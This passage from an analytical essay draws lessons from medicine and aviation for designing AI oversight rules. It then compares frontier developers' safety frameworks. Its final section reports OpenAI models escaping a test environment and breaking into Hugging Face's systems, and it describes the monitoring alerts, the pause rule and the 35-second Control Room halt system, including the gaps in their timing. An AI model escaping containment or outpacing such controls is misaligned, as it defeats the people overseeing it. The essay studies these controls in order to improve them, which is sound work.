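Evidence from other fields supports the claim more directly. In 1996 Amy Edmondson reported that better-led hospital nursing units had higher recorded rates of medication errors, apparently because nurses there felt safe enough to report them. Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report incidents confidentially and without punishment. Reports rose from 15 in the year before the new system to 980 in its first year. The same reform made reporting compulsory and failure to report an offence, so the increase can't be attributed to immunity alone. The combination is still a good model, because it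 protects people who report their mistakes and penalises those who don't.

Harsh penalties could also make reviewers reject sound outputs. Suppose a reviewer suffers *A* if she approves a wrong letter and *B* if she holds up a correct one. She protects herself best by holding any letter whose chance of being wrong is above

*B* / (*A* + *B*).

If a wrong letter costs the council £400 and a needless delay costs £40, the council wants her to hold any letter with more than a 9% chance of being wrong. She will do that if her own penalties have the same ten-to-one ratio. If her manager makes the penalty for a wrong letter ten times harsher and leaves the penalty for a needless delay unchanged, her cut-off falls to 1%. If 200 letters each have a 5% chance of being wrong, she now holds all of them, even though about 190 are fine.

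Doctors seem to respond in roughly this way. Kessler and McClellan (1996) compared American states that had limited malpractice liability with states that hadn't. Limits that directly reduced the pressure on doctors cut hospital spending on elderly heart patients by 5% to 9%, without substantially affecting deaths or complications. Some later studies found smaller effects or none, and ordering an unnecessary test isn't quite the same as rejecting an AI's answer, but the direction of the effect is consistent with the formula. A department can easily check its own reviewers by counting how many of the letters they held were correct.

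The council could therefore write: "If you report your own mistake by the end of the next working day, we will not discipline you for it unless you acted recklessly. Hiding a mistake breaks this rule. Each month the head of payments counts both the correct letters we held and the wrong letters we sent."

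## Short checklists and decision aids in medicine and aviation

The benefits department's rule might run to four pages if written out in full, and a caseworker with four minutes for each letter won't reread it every time. She will work from memory, and people who work from memory tend to skip steps that seldom make a difference. Hospitals and airlines have dealt with this by condensing long guidance into checklists and decision aids. A checklist is a short list of items that people confirm at a fixed point in the work. A decision aid turns a few observations into a recommended or required action.

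### The parts of a checklist

Pilots' checklists go back to 1935, when a prototype Boeing bomber crashed because its crew forgot to release a lock on the controls. The surgeon Atul Gawande, who helped bring checklists into operating rooms, describes in *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009) how Boeing's specialists write theirs.

A checklist needs a fixed pause in the work, ideally just before a step that is hard to undo, such as take-off or the first cut. The list for each pause should be short. Gawande reports a rule of thumb of five to nine items, because people start taking shortcuts after 60 to 90 seconds. The list should therefore include only items that are dangerous to miss and that competent people sometimes miss.

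Someone also has to read the checklist aloud. O'Connor, Reddin and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical checklists*, surveyed 107 operating-theatre staff at an Irish hospital and recommended giving this job to one person, the circulating nurse, much as a rule needs a single owner. The timing of the checklist matters too. Staff there usually went through it when the anaesthetists were busiest, and anaesthetists were the least positive about it.

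People use checklists in two ways. With "read-do", the reader calls out an item, someone does it, and the reader moves on to the next. This suits emergencies, in which people have little practice and can't trust their memories. With "do-confirm", people do the work as usual, then stop to check that they have left nothing out. This interrupts skilled people less, so it suits routine work.

The team behind the best-known surgical checklist wanted such lists to be "short, extremely simple, and carefully tested in the real world", according to Harvard School of Public Health's *Hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications*. Drafters tend to neglect the testing, so a hospital can end up requiring a pause that much of the team is too busy to join.

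### The WHO's 19 items

The World Health Organization (WHO) published its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The team goes through it aloud, mostly in the do-confirm way.

| Pause | Who takes part | What they confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in, before anaesthesia (7 items) | At least the nurse and the anaesthetist | The patient has confirmed their identity, the site, the procedure and consent; someone has marked the site; the anaesthesia equipment and drugs are ready; the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, works; any allergy; any airway risk; any risk of heavy blood loss |
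| Time out, before the first cut (7 items) | The whole team | Everyone has given their name and role; the patient, site and procedure are right; the surgeon's concerns; the anaesthetist's concerns; the nurses' concerns; antibiotics within the past hour, if needed; essential scans are on display |
| Sign out, before the patient leaves the room (5 items) | Nurse, surgeon and anaesthetist | The name of the procedure; the count of needles, sponges and instruments; labels on specimens; faulty equipment; main concerns for recovery |

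A person can verify some items on a surgical checklist by looking, such as whether the oximeter is working. Other items are there only to make people talk. When the surgeon says how much blood the patient may lose, the anaesthetist can prepare for it, and a junior nurse who has already given her name may find it easier to speak up later.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports results from eight hospitals that tried the checklist in eight countries, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The study compared 3,733 patients operated on before the hospitals adopted it with 3,955 operated on afterwards. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

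Later papers report different figures for the fall in deaths. O'Connor and colleagues give 47%, while Lacassie, Ferdinand and colleagues (2016), in *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, give 53%. The original rates support 47% (0.7/1.5). The 53% looks like the share of deaths that remained (0.8/1.5).

The reason patients did better is less clear. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, including antibiotics, a sponge count and spoken confirmation of the patient's identity. Staff completed all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist and 56.7% afterwards. But hospitals that improved more on these steps did not consistently see larger improvements in patients' health. At one hospital in a rich country, staff completed all six for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%.

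At another hospital, in a poorer country, staff never completed all six steps for any patient in either period, yet complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, the largest drop of all. But they gave antibiotics properly to 96% of the patients who needed them, up from 30%, and infections of the surgical wound fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Antibiotics probably account for much of the improvement at this hospital. The six steps can't explain the change at the first hospital. Staff there may have talked to each other more or taken more care because of the study, or the change may have been due to chance.

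The study had no comparison hospitals, so it can't separate these explanations. The results were the same whether or not an observer was in the room, but staff knew about the project either way. The death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the four hospitals in poorer countries, which was statistically significant. In the four hospitals in richer countries, it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not significant and could be chance.

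### Ontario's much smaller effect

A larger test came from Ontario, where the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before adoption with three months afterwards, covering more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals. The risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and that of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

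Ontario's results rule out anything close to a halving of deaths but leave room for a modest benefit, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. If the observed difference were real, it would mean about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would justify the few minutes the checklist takes per operation.

Ontario's patients also had less to gain from the checklist. About 61% of the operations were day cases, and the death rate beforehand was already lower than in the WHO study's richer hospitals. Much of the improvement in the WHO study came from places where staff often forgot basic steps.

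### Did Ontario's surgeons use the checklist?

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted this in an editorial excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Researchers who watched operations elsewhere had found a wide gap between reported and actual use. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues collected the American figures below and summarized the British and Dutch ones in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (2015).

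| Place | Official position | What observers or researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Ten hospitals in Colorado | Over 90% of hospitals in a state survey had adopted the checklist | Team confirmed the patient and procedure in 95% to 99% of operations, stopped other activity in 77%, introduced themselves in 30% and discussed blood loss in 19% |
| Five hospitals in the UK | Audits showed use in 95% of operations | Active participation in 73%; all the information shared in 55% |
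| One hospital in the Netherlands | Mandatory | Fully completed in 39% |

The Colorado figures are especially useful because ordinary theatre staff observed the 854 operations discreetly, so the teams had no reason to change their behaviour. Skipping introductions may be harmless in a team that works together every day, but leaving out the anaesthetist's concerns is harder to excuse, and teams discussed these in only 39% of operations.

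A completed form may not show that staff did the checks properly. Aveling, McCulloch and Dixon-Woods (2013), in *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals*, separate three questions: whether staff use the list at all, whether they go through every item, and whether they carry out each check as intended. At two British hospitals, staff filled in every form but sometimes did the "before anaesthesia" checks on a patient who was already asleep. At a hospital in sub-Saharan Africa, nurses always ticked the box for marking the surgical site, although the hospital had no markers. One nurse ticked "specimen is correctly labelled" while the specimen was still inside the patient. Some staff there feared that a form filled in honestly could be used against them.

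A rough calculation can test whether poor use explains Ontario's result. Suppose a fully completed checklist cuts deaths by 47%, as in the WHO study, and an incomplete one does nothing. If Ontario's teams completed 55% of their checklists, like the British teams, deaths should have fallen by about 26%, which is outside the confidence interval. At the Dutch rate of 39%, deaths should have fallen by 18%, which is just inside it. Poor use could therefore explain the whole gap only if Ontario's teams completed fewer than about 43% of their checklists. That is possible, since nobody observed them. But the explanation is less convincing because the WHO study's hospitals also left out many steps and still reported a 47% fall.

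After the Dutch hospital adopted the checklist, the odds of death fell by 77% among patients with a completed list and didn't fall among the rest. Some of this difference would have appeared even if the checklist did nothing, because teams were most likely to skip items in emergencies, when patients were sicker to begin with.

Lacassie and colleagues found that the odds of death were 27% lower after a Chilean hospital adopted the surgical checklist. They compared 2005–2009 with 2009–2012, so surgery could have improved for other reasons over that time, and they did not measure how well staff used the checklist. Poor use probably explains part of Ontario's result. The WHO study also seems likely to have overstated the benefit, because its hospitals were not typical. They had volunteered, and they had full-time data collectors and visits from the research team.

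### A checklist that nurses could enforce

Doctors often give intensive-care patients drugs through a central line, a tube that ends in a large vein near the heart. Bacteria can enter the blood along the tube. According to *How a simple checklist changed one hospitals approach to bloodstream infections* in Today's Hospitalist, staff at the hospital that first tried a checklist for these lines cut an 80-page official guideline to five points and told nurses to make sure every clinician followed them.

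Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, then took the approach to 103 intensive-care units, nearly all of them in Michigan. Clinicians had to:

- wash their hands
- use full sterile barriers when inserting the line
- clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine
- avoid the groin if possible
- remove lines that the patient no longer needed

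Staff stopped a clinician who skipped a step, except in an emergency. This consequence took effect before any harm occurred, and a nurse could impose it on a doctor.

The median unit went from 2.7 infections per 1,000 days of line use to none within three months. Some infections continued, as the average rate was still 1.4 after 18 months, down from 7.7. At that rate, a unit with 450 days of line use a quarter would average 0.6 infections a quarter, so it would record none in about half of all quarters by chance alone.

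The five points were also only part of the programme. Each unit put the supplies on one cart and received regular reports of its infections. The researchers asked hospital chiefs to stock chlorhexidine, an antiseptic that only 19% of the hospitals had included in their central-line kits. The units also introduced a daily goals sheet and a wider safety programme. Pronovost and colleagues did not test the parts separately and had no control group. When England later ran a similar programme, infections fell by about as much, but they were also falling in units that had not started it yet. Still, the Michigan programme made the right antiseptic readily available, which a list alone could not have done.

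### Lists for a crisis

The best experimental evidence concerns rare emergencies. In a 2013 trial, 17 operating-room teams from three American institutions worked through 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its scenarios. Teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps when they had the checklists and 23% when they relied on memory. Every team did better with the checklists.

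Because each team worked under both conditions, differences in skill between teams can't explain the result. However, no patient was at risk, and the researchers counted completed steps instead of survival. A team with those steps listed in front of it should score well on that measure. This matters less if the steps are known to save lives, and it fits the reasoning behind read-do lists, which is that few anaesthetists handle a massive haemorrhage often enough to remember every step under pressure.

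### NEWS2: a score that summons a doctor

A checklist reminds people what to do once they know it is time to act. British hospitals use a decision aid, the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), to help staff notice when that time has come. The Royal College of Physicians published it in 2017, and NHS England later made it compulsory for adults in acute hospitals. Staff take six measurements, score each from 0 to 3 depending on how abnormal it is, and add 2 points if the patient is receiving oxygen.

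The invented patient below has a chest infection. The points follow the scoring table reproduced in *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* (Woolfe Loftus, Smith and Aitken, 2025).

| Measurement | 2 pm | 6 pm | 7 pm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 18 (0 points) | 21 (2) | 22 (2) |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% (1) | 95% (1) | 95% (1) |
| Receiving oxygen | No (0) | No (0) | Yes (2) |
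| Systolic blood pressure | 118 (0) | 114 (0) | 112 (0) |
| Pulse | 92 (1) | 104 (1) | 108 (1) |
| Consciousness | Alert (0) | Alert (0) | Alert (0) |
| Temperature | 37.8°C (0) | 38.4°C (1) | 38.4°C (1) |
| **Total** | **2** | **5** | **7** |

At 2 pm the nurse only has to repeat the measurements within four to six hours. At a score of 5, a clinician trained to assess acutely ill patients has to review the patient urgently, and staff repeat the measurements at least every hour. At 7, a team with critical-care skills has to assess her as an emergency, and staff monitor her continuously. None of her readings is alarming, and a busy nurse might have dismissed each one, but staff call the doctor because of the total score.

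The chart links a threshold to a responder and an action, which most AI policies fail to do. It sets intervals for repeating measurements but doesn't define "urgent" in minutes. National guidance since 2024 has set more exact deadlines for suspected sepsis. Doctors should give antibiotics within one hour to a patient who scores 7 or more, and may take up to three hours to investigate one who scores 5 or 6.

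### What the alerts cost

Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, calculated what would happen if a large Birmingham hospital responded to every alert. They used scores from about 78,000 admissions and counted how often a patient died or needed unplanned intensive care within 24 hours. They excluded patients with a do-not-resuscitate decision and assumed each review takes an hour.

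| Threshold | Patients who reach it per 100 per day | Deaths and intensive-care admissions that it would have flagged | Reviews for each one flagged | Full-time clinicians needed per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.6 | 66% | 141 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 12.3 | 46% | 52 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 4.1 | 26% | 25 | 0.9 |

The workload columns count each patient once a day, at their highest score. If every score of 5 or more led to its own review, there would be 37.6 alerts per 100 patients per day and the hospital would need 7.8 clinicians. The two middle columns use only the first score of each day, so later readings would catch some of the patients that the first score missed.

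Even so, at a threshold of 5, staff would review 52 patients for each one who was about to die or need intensive care, and the first score would miss more than half of the patients who were. Pankhurst and colleagues could not calculate the best threshold because there is little evidence on how many lives these reviews save. They warn that answering alerts could take doctors away from patients already identified by a nurse or on a routine ward round.

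In practice, staff don't answer every alert. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* (Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues, 2024) examined 35,991 sets of measurements taken from patients with lung disease at a Nottingham hospital on evenings, nights and weekends. A quarter of the sets scored 5 or more, and only 6.5% of those led to an urgent medical review. Many of the rest were probably repeat readings from patients who already had a treatment plan, so the figure doesn't mean doctors ignored 93.5% of sick patients. Experienced nurses filtered the alerts and also called doctors to patients scoring below 5, who accounted for 14.7% of all urgent reviews.

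The nurses seem to have used information that the score lacks. NEWS2 adds 2 points for supplemental oxygen, whatever the flow. If the patient in the example needed three times as much oxygen by 8 pm, her score could stay at 7. Nurses were up to three times as likely to call a doctor when a patient's need for oxygen was rising. Reviews of patients who scored exactly 5 were the least likely to change the treatment (38%, compared with 58% overall), perhaps because staff requested many of these reviews only to follow the protocol.

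Not all departures from the protocol are good judgement. Woolfe Loftus and colleagues cite observational research in which 42% of nursing staff's actions to detect deterioration departed from it, including inaccurate breathing counts and late records. Jacobs, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Audit on the Appropriateness of Monitoring Frequencies and Clinical Escalation*, checked 476 scores from nine patients on a psychiatric ward for older adults. Staff had repeated the measurements as often as recommended after only 42% of these scores. In the worst cases, they left patients who needed hourly checks unchecked for up to 12 hours. The audit covered one small ward, where patients stayed for months and staff may have come to see their high scores as normal.

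Hospitals can let staff use discretion and still keep a record of it. Woolfe Loftus and colleagues also describe a trial in which nurses could move the score up or down after assessing the patient. Deaths within 30 days were no worse than with the standard score. Unlike an alert that a nurse quietly ignores, an adjusted score leaves a record that someone can examine later.

### When pilots must abandon a landing

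Airlines have a stricter rule for landings. An approach is "stabilised" when the aircraft is on the right path, at the right speed and fully set up to land. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent non-profit, published criteria that many airlines have adapted. The crew must meet them by 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud, or by 500 feet in clear weather. From there the aircraft should need only small corrections. Its speed must be between the reference landing speed and 20 knots above it, and it must descend no faster than 1,000 feet a minute. The crew must also have set the landing gear and flaps and finished their checklists. If the aircraft is outside any of these limits at that height or afterwards, the pilots must "go around", which means climbing away and trying again.

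Suppose an airliner descends through 1,000 feet in cloud at 25 knots above its reference speed, with everything else in order. The captain expects to lose the extra speed within half a minute, and is probably right. The rule still requires a go-around, so it is entrenched in Schauer's sense. The justification is that a pilot busy correcting an approach is poorly placed to judge whether the correction will work.

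Pilots mostly ignore the rule to go around when an approach is unstabilised. In its 2017 report on go-around decisions, the Flight Safety Foundation estimated that about 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstabilised and found that crews abandon only about 3% of those. In 10,000 approaches, then, about 375 would be unstabilised and crews would abandon about 11 of them. An earlier analysis for the Foundation concluded that a go-around could have prevented 83% of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, over a 16-year period.

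The Foundation's researchers surveyed more than 2,000 pilots to find out why pilots continue unstabilised approaches. Those who had continued one reported being less aware of the aircraft's state, discussing less with their colleague and seeing less risk in landing than those who had gone around. Many considered the criteria unrealistic, and they expected little reaction from their company if they carried on. The pilots were recalling past events and may have given neater reasons than they had at the time. But their view of the risk is easy to understand, since nearly every unstabilised approach ends in a normal landing, and each one makes the limits seem more excessive.

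A go-around also has risks. Pilots rarely practise it with every engine at full power and the aircraft close to the ground, and about one in ten reports of go-arounds described a potentially hazardous outcome. The Foundation therefore proposed that airlines separate the point by which an approach should be stable from the lower point at which the crew must abandon it, and set limits that pilots would agree are dangerous to exceed, instead of relying on stricter enforcement alone. The rule would be laxer on paper, but a limit that crews respect half the time would be more useful than one they respect 3% of the time.

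### From operating rooms to AI outputs

None of these studies involved checking AI, so applying them to the benefits department is a matter of judgement. The fixed pause carries over best. The department can place it just before a letter goes out and enforce it more reliably than a hospital can, because software can keep the "send" button inactive until the caseworker has finished the check. The nurses in Michigan had to enforce the pause by confronting a doctor. Ticked boxes are as unreliable in an office as in an operating theatre, which is another reason to make the caseworker type in the figure from the claimant's file.

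Checklists are much less suited to catching errors in AI output. Most items on the WHO checklist guard against forgetting something the team knows how to do. An AI-drafted letter with a wrong sum looks finished, so a caseworker can sincerely answer yes to "Is the sum correct?" A checklist can make sure she opens the file, but she may still miss that the system applied last year's rate.

The number of cases is another obstacle. A surgical team might pause for a few operations a day, but eight caseworkers sharing 720 letters a day each check 90. At five seconds an item, a 19-item checklist would take each caseworker almost two and a half hours a day. By the fortieth letter, they would no longer be paying attention to the questions, especially when reading them to themselves. Two or three items are probably the limit for an ordinary letter. A longer read-do list makes more sense for when the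 system fails, because a duty caseworker who has never had to pause it is in much the same position as an anaesthetist facing a rare haemorrhage.

A department that wants a warning score like NEWS2 should first apply the threshold to a few months of old letters and count the alerts, as Pankhurst and colleagues did with patients. A model's stated confidence isn't independent evidence in the way a patient's pulse is, because it comes from the system under review. A new version of the model can also suddenly change what a score of 95% means, whereas a pulse of 104 will mean the same next year.

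The Flight Safety Foundation could find out how rarely crews go around because airlines record both when an aircraft breaks the limits and what the pilots do next. The council's log should likewise show every day on which errors reached the limit, whether or not anyone paused the system. If errors reached the limit on 30 days last year and caseworkers paused the system only once, the head of payments needs to ask them whether the limit is too low or they fear the backlog, and then raise the limit or deal with the backlog.

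## How frontier AI developers write rules for themselves

An airline can set its own limits for abandoning a landing, but a regulator inspects it and can ground its aircraft. When frontier AI developers began writing safety limits in 2023, nobody had that power over them. Each company chose its own thresholds, ran the tests, judged the results and could rewrite the limits later.

### If-then commitments

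Most of these policies began with "if-then" commitments: if a model reaches a specified capability, the developer must have stated safeguards in place before going further. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, helped develop the idea. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author worked on the idea with METR, describes one aim as creating a "forcing function". If a company has said publicly that training a model with ability X is unsafe without safeguard Y, it has a strong reason to finish Y in time.

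People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can support the same commitment if it takes effect only when a model reaches a dangerous capability. For example, someone who doubts that a model will ever help a novice make a biological weapon loses little by promising to have safeguards in place if one can.

Anthropic's commitment took effect in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4, its first model to need the safeguards of ASL-3, the company's third "AI Safety Level". The model needed them because evaluators found that it might help novices build such weapons. On the day of the release, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic had dropped a 2023 promise to define the fourth level, including tests to warn of it, before reaching the third. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one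 contained capability thresholds for the fourth level, though it lacked the detailed warning tests.

An if-then commitment also needs a test that can show whether its condition has been met. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models came close to some thresholds, but the company could not establish whether they had crossed them. In biology, the available tests could neither rule out a high risk nor demonstrate one.

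Suppose a threshold is 60% on a set of 50 test tasks and a model solves 28 of them, or 56%. With so few tasks, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 69%. One reviewer will conclude that the model is below the threshold, and another will object that it might be above. The developer should specify in its commitment, before testing, which view prevails. Anthropic took the cautious view with Opus 4 and applied the stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

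### Three frameworks compared

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks after Anthropic did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model at "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a model at "Critical" could open new ones. The current version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would update the framework. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The table uses the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025.

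| | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and a separate trust | A corporate governance body |
| On what threshold | High or Critical capability | Described abilities in weapons, sabotage and automated research | Critical capability levels, with earlier warning tests |
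| By when | Before deployment at High; during development at Critical | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months; 30 days to analyse an internal model that is significantly riskier than earlier ones | Before external release, and before some large-scale internal use |
| With what consequence | No deployment until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk | Published analysis; a duty to delay only in certain competitive situations | No release until the governance body accepts the safety case |
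| Loosened | May relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | No longer promises to hold back whatever rivals do | |
| Tightened | Separate reports on whether safeguards work | Regular Risk Reports; the trust can demand outside review | Added manipulation and wider coverage of internal use |

All three leave the last step to judgement, since somebody has to decide whether a risk is "sufficiently" small or a safety case good enough. Google DeepMind aims to reduce risks to a manageable level. In a blog post, Winsome Marketing asks what would then count as unacceptable. The question is fair, although the post wrongly attributes the framework to OpenAI.

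OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* attaches conditions to the exception that lets the company adjust its own rules when a rival is careless. OpenAI promises to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met these conditions.

### What Anthropic loosened and tightened

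Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, and the early revisions already made it more flexible. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the short deadline led to rushed testing. That reason is believable, but the lapse came to light only because the old rule set an exact deadline.

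Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, regardless of what other developers did. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced this commitment with public goals, regular reports and recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that stopping while other developers continued could make the world less safe, because those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

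Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires delay in two situations involving a model that could automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, and Anthropic's safeguards are worse.

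Suppose Anthropic and one rival are each a month away from such a model. Anthropic has no clear lead and the rival's safeguards are weak, so neither condition is met and the policy requires no delay, even though a delay would be most valuable in this kind of race. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases as well.

Other changes made the policy stricter. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that rivals already create, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can no longer approve the Risk Report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the board's members. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers. An update in July required Anthropic to disclose each place where it has removed material from a public report, but also cut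 the number of staff who must see the full report, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

The threshold for automated research shows how hard it can be to write a precise trigger. One way to cross it is for AI to progress twice as fast as before, if automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration looks likely. Twice as fast means two years of progress in one, so if the combined effect of more computing power and better methods normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

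Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, a model could do most of the company's research without crossing this part of the threshold if other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace steady. Anthropic defends this wording by arguing that a steady trend may well continue, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

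### OpenAI's "holistic judgment"

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026, mainly to meet its legal duties under California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The framework defines the risks it covers partly by numerical thresholds, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. It also sorts capabilities into three tiers.

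| Tier | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little beyond public resources, or help with known methods | Minimal advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Completes multi-step tasks, but below expert level; deceives only when heavily prompted |
| 2 | Lets small groups scale up attacks, for example by automating them | Lets novices with basic training create known threats | Works like a human expert and can reliably evade detection in tests |
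| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Helps experts develop dangerous new threats, or completes the work without people | Outperforms the best experts and may evade control unnoticed |

Most of the loss-of-control tiers are "exploratory". A fourth risk, harmful manipulation, has no tiers because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address it better than testing before release.

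Before deploying a model, OpenAI tests it against performance levels it set in advance. A model that reaches one of these levels may have crossed into a new tier, but the score alone doesn't establish that. OpenAI also considers experts' attempts to misuse the model, outside evaluations and the quality of the tests. The final decision reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model without further safeguards.

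Parts of the framework are specific enough to count as rules. OpenAI must reassess the framework at least once every 12 months, consider updating the reports on its most capable models every six months, and publish material changes to the framework within 30 days. Anyone can check whether OpenAI meets the 30-day deadline, but the deadline allows a change to take effect up to a month before the public sees it. By contrast, Anthropic publishes each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect.

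The framework isn't specific enough about how to assign a model to a tier. Two careful people could read the same test results and expert opinions, choose different tiers, and both claim to have followed the framework. In Schauer's terms, the preset levels are rules of thumb, because OpenAI can set one aside whenever its overall judgement conflicts with it. The framework also doesn't list the levels, so an outsider couldn't tell when OpenAI had set one aside.

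Developers have good reasons not to judge whether a model is dangerous by a test score alone. Tests measure danger only indirectly, and better tools or prompting can make a model more capable after the test. OpenAI therefore treats a single result as a lower bound on what a model can do. A developer could also train a model to score just under a fixed limit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, which are easier to check but have these weaknesses.

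OpenAI could keep most of the flexibility by letting reviewers use their judgement mainly to raise a model's tier. A model that reached the preset level would be placed in the higher tier, and reviewers could also move up a model that scored lower. To move a model down, a named executive would have to sign and publish a reason. The framework currently makes two OpenAI companies, one American and one Irish, responsible for compliance, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more on who decides about deployment.

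OpenAI treated its model Astra more strictly than its Frontier Governance Framework requires. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it "couldn't rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and paused internal work with the model that didn't yet meet stronger security requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* reports. By 1 September it had more evidence and, in *Path to Astra*, designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level. The framework describes OpenAI as having treated uncertain cases as if they had crossed a threshold, but doesn't require it to do so, so the company could decide differently next time without breaking the framework.

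### Thirty minutes, thirty more and 35 seconds

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The rules OpenAI adopted afterwards are much closer to those of a nuclear control room than to OpenAI's frameworks. OpenAI published the first set on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and the others followed in November.

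| Rule | Time limit | What starts the clock | Published timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue an alert | 30 minutes, as an aim | Monitoring picks up a concern | Within 15 minutes of a real breach; about 30 minutes after the escape in a replay |
| Show that the alert is false, or pause the work | 30 minutes | The alert reaches the response teams | A person began reviewing within 3 minutes in the same real breach |
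| Stop the model's output | 35 seconds at most | The halt system receives an order | None |
| Review safety before the next stage | No limit; the model waits | A team wants to move the model on | None |

The second rule is the best drafted. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that alerts about likely breaches of critical security boundaries go to the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't determine within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Anyone who wants to keep a training run going therefore has to find evidence that the alert is false.

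In August the rule covered all tool use by Astra, as well as evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which models of a certain capability used tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by 20%. That is enough that a manager under pressure might want to cut the monitoring after a few uneventful months.

The halt system, called Control Room, followed on 9 November. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

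1. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case.
2. The job gets an identification number from Control Room and has to present it whenever it requests output from a model.
3. The software that runs the model asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. After an order to stop, Control Room refuses all further requests from that job.

The delay can last up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions instead of checking each one afresh. If Control Room fails, every job loses access to the models. Control Room doesn't rely on the researchers' own code, which matters because that code changes all the time.

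CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem or decide how to respond. If OpenAI used each of its time limits in full, just over an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and the model's last output.

The half-hour limit for deciding would probably have been fast enough in July. OpenAI replayed the record of the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring in place, and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that an alert came about 30 minutes after the models escaped. In the real incident, the models reached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after escaping, so teams that took the full half-hour to decide would still have had more than 29 hours left. But OpenAI was testing its monitoring on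 an incident it already knew about, and a faster model might need only minutes to reach another company's systems.

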